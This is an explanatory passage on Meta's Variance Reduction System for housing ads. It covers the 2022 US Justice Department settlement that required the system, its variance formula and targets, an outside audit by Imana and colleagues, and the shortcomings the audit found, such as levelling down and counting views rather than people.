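In the United States, Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes because of a settlement with the federal government. The settlement also led to the largest known attempt to correct exposure by group.

### The Meta settlement and the VRS

The US Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, the complaint alleged that the algorithms that chose who saw housing ads relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. A court approved the settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing, according to Reuters (2022), and paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum. It also dropped a tool that helped advertisers find people similar to their existing customers, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System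 (VRS). If the system had fallen short, the Justice Department would have taken the case to court.

The VRS compares two sets of figures. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ads that Meta showed to the ad's eligible audience in the previous 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the views of this particular ad. The formula is

variance = ½ × Σ | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

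with the sum taken over the groups. Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50 percent, and a flat's ad gets 40 percent of its views from men and 60 percent from women. The variance is half of 10 plus 10, or 10 percent, which is the share of views that would have to move from women to men.

For race, Meta uses four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other). If their eligible ratios are 20, 20, 50 and 10 percent and their delivery ratios are 12, 16, 62 and 10 percent, the variance is 12 percent.

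The eligible ratio is based on views, not people. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but each woman sees 300 ads a month and each man 200, the target is 60 percent women. Apart from that, the measure is a form of demographic parity for the audience. It leaves out who is more likely to click, which platforms usually cite in their defence.

In January 2023 the Justice Department (2023) told the court the targets the two sides had agreed on. The table gives the share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit.

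| Limit on variance | Ads with over 1,000 views, by April 2023 | Same ads, by December 2023 | Ads with at least 300 views, by December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 56.8% |

To meet them, the VRS changes the advertiser's bid in the ad auction. While an ad runs, the system regularly measures its variance, and a machine-learning model decides for each potential viewer whether to raise or lower the bid. According to Imana and colleagues, the model doesn't receive the viewer's race or sex. It gets the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, and predicts which change will bring the groups closer to their targets. To do this, the model presumably has to learn something close to race, even though the design appears to avoid treating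 individuals by race.

The platform could close the gap in who sees the sawmill's ad by changing the bid for either women or men. At a bid of 2 dollars, the ad's total value was 0.07 for a man and 0.03 for a woman, against 0.05 for the best rival ad, so only men saw it. If the platform raised the bid for women above 4 dollars, they would see the ad too. If it instead cut the bid for men below 1.33 dollars, neither group would see it.

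This kind of equality is called levelling down, which means giving the better-off group less without giving the worse-off group more. Discrimination law is poorly equipped to prevent it, because a claimant has to point to someone who was treated better. In *Cresco* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice did temporarily require levelling up. Austria gave members of four churches a paid holiday on Good Friday, and the Court held that private employers must offer it to everyone until parliament changed the law, which it could do in any way that restored equality.

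### What an outside test found

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance. Meta proposed the firm, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and paid it. Guidehouse's reports covered, among other things, its recalculation of the variance and Meta's method of estimating race. Meta gave the firm totals every four months but no information about costs, and the firm ran no ads of its own.

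In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues ran two copies each of ordinary ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. They declared one copy a housing ad, which switched on the VRS, and left the other undeclared. Every ad ran for 24 hours on a 20-dollar budget, and each pair went to balanced audiences of 30,000 people drawn from voter records. They tested race and sex separately and repeated each test on three audiences, for a total of 36 paired experiments.

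| Result | Without the VRS | With the VRS |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by race | Above 10% in 18 of 18 tests | Below 10% in 18 of 18, and below 5% in 15 |
| Variance by sex | Below 5% in 15 of 18 tests | Somewhat lower in some tests |
| People reached, on average | | 9.8% fewer |
| Cost of reaching 1,000 people, on average | | 12% higher |

So the VRS did what the settlement required. The size of the improvement is less certain, because outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratios. Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that had the VRS, which makes those ads look closer to the target. They also sent the two copies to different people so that the copies wouldn't bid against each other, but rival advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than the other. Still, the pattern held for race in every test.

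The advertiser paid a higher price for the improvement, and because the budget was fixed, fewer people saw the ad. For the hair product, which the platform otherwise showed mostly to Black users and women, both groups lost exposure in four of six tests. In a fifth test, one group lost a lot of exposure without a matching gain for the other.

Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, where it seemed to do very little. Black users made up 60 to 65 percent of the viewers of the hair ad without the VRS, 43 to 44 percent when the researchers declared it a housing ad, and 55 to 60 percent when they declared it a job or credit ad. These results come from only one ad and three audiences. But Meta had promised no public targets for job ads, the subject of the Dutch and French complaints, and the test suggests that it tolerated much larger gaps for them than for housing ads.

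### What the targets left out

The settlement's measure counts views, but what matters to someone looking for a flat is whether she sees the ad at all. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If men and women have equal eligible ratios, the ad's variance by sex is zero. They recommend counting the people reached in each group instead.

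The targets also count every ad above the minimum size equally, whether it has a thousand views or a million, and Meta can choose which ads miss the limit. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used a sample of almost 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion views in total, and assumed that housing ads vary in size in a similar way. The target for race lets 19 percent of ads exceed the 10 percent limit. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 79 percent of all views. Under the 5 percent limit, which 39 percent of ads may exceed, the figure would be 90 percent. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta let its largest ads miss the limit. They propose setting separate targets for small and large advertisers and having the outside reviewer check which ads miss the limit.

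The targets do not prevent levelling down. It would help to require that an ad get at least as many views with the correction as without it. It would also help to make Meta share the cost.

A much simpler correction did better in their tests. They split 20 dollars equally among four separate campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined result with a single 20-dollar campaign under the VRS. In the large majority of 36 comparisons, the separate campaigns reached more people in every group and cost less per person reached. The VRS therefore cost more because of how Meta built it.

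Splitting the budget equally between groups doesn't buy equal numbers of views if one group costs more to reach, as the state agency that advertised on Google found when it split its spending by sex. Each characteristic the advertiser adds also multiplies the number of campaigns. Advertisers of housing, jobs or credit can't split their budgets by sex on Meta, which doesn't let them target ads by sex, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them.

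It would also have to do so openly by race and sex. That makes the method easier to understand than the VRS, and probably easier to attack in court. An advertiser or user who objects to race-conscious delivery could point to an explicit budget for each race, whereas the VRS has only a model that adjusts bids. After *Ricci* and *Ames*, a cautious company lawyer might well prefer the VRS, even though it costs more and reaches fewer people.

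### After the settlement

Meta's agreement with the government ran until 27 June 2026, and the Justice Department had said court oversight would last until then. Neither side appears to have announced an extension or said whether Meta still uses the VRS. The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability, so it has little reason to seek an extension.

Meta's limits on advertisers remain in place. Under its *Special Ad Categories* rules, updated in May 2026, advertisers must declare ads for housing, jobs or financial products in the US, Canada or Europe. They can't choose the viewers' sex or exclude places or interests, and they generally have to include all adults from 18 up. Meta's *Discriminatory Practices* policy also requires them to declare such ads and use approved targeting options. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published terms, found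 almost no difference in Meta's page on these categories between 28 June and 1 August. But the limits date from an earlier settlement and concern what advertisers may select. They don't control which eligible users Meta then shows the ad to, which was the reason for the VRS.

If Meta has switched off the VRS, it may have made itself easier to sue, because private claimants under the Fair Housing Act could cite the VRS as a less discriminatory alternative that Meta ran for more than three years. Meta would answer that ads reached fewer people at a higher price under the system.

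Outsiders can check whether the VRS still works by repeating Imana and colleagues' test, running the same ad with and without the housing label to see whether the gap between Black and white viewers still closes. At 20 dollars an ad, all 36 pairs would cost 1,440 dollars.
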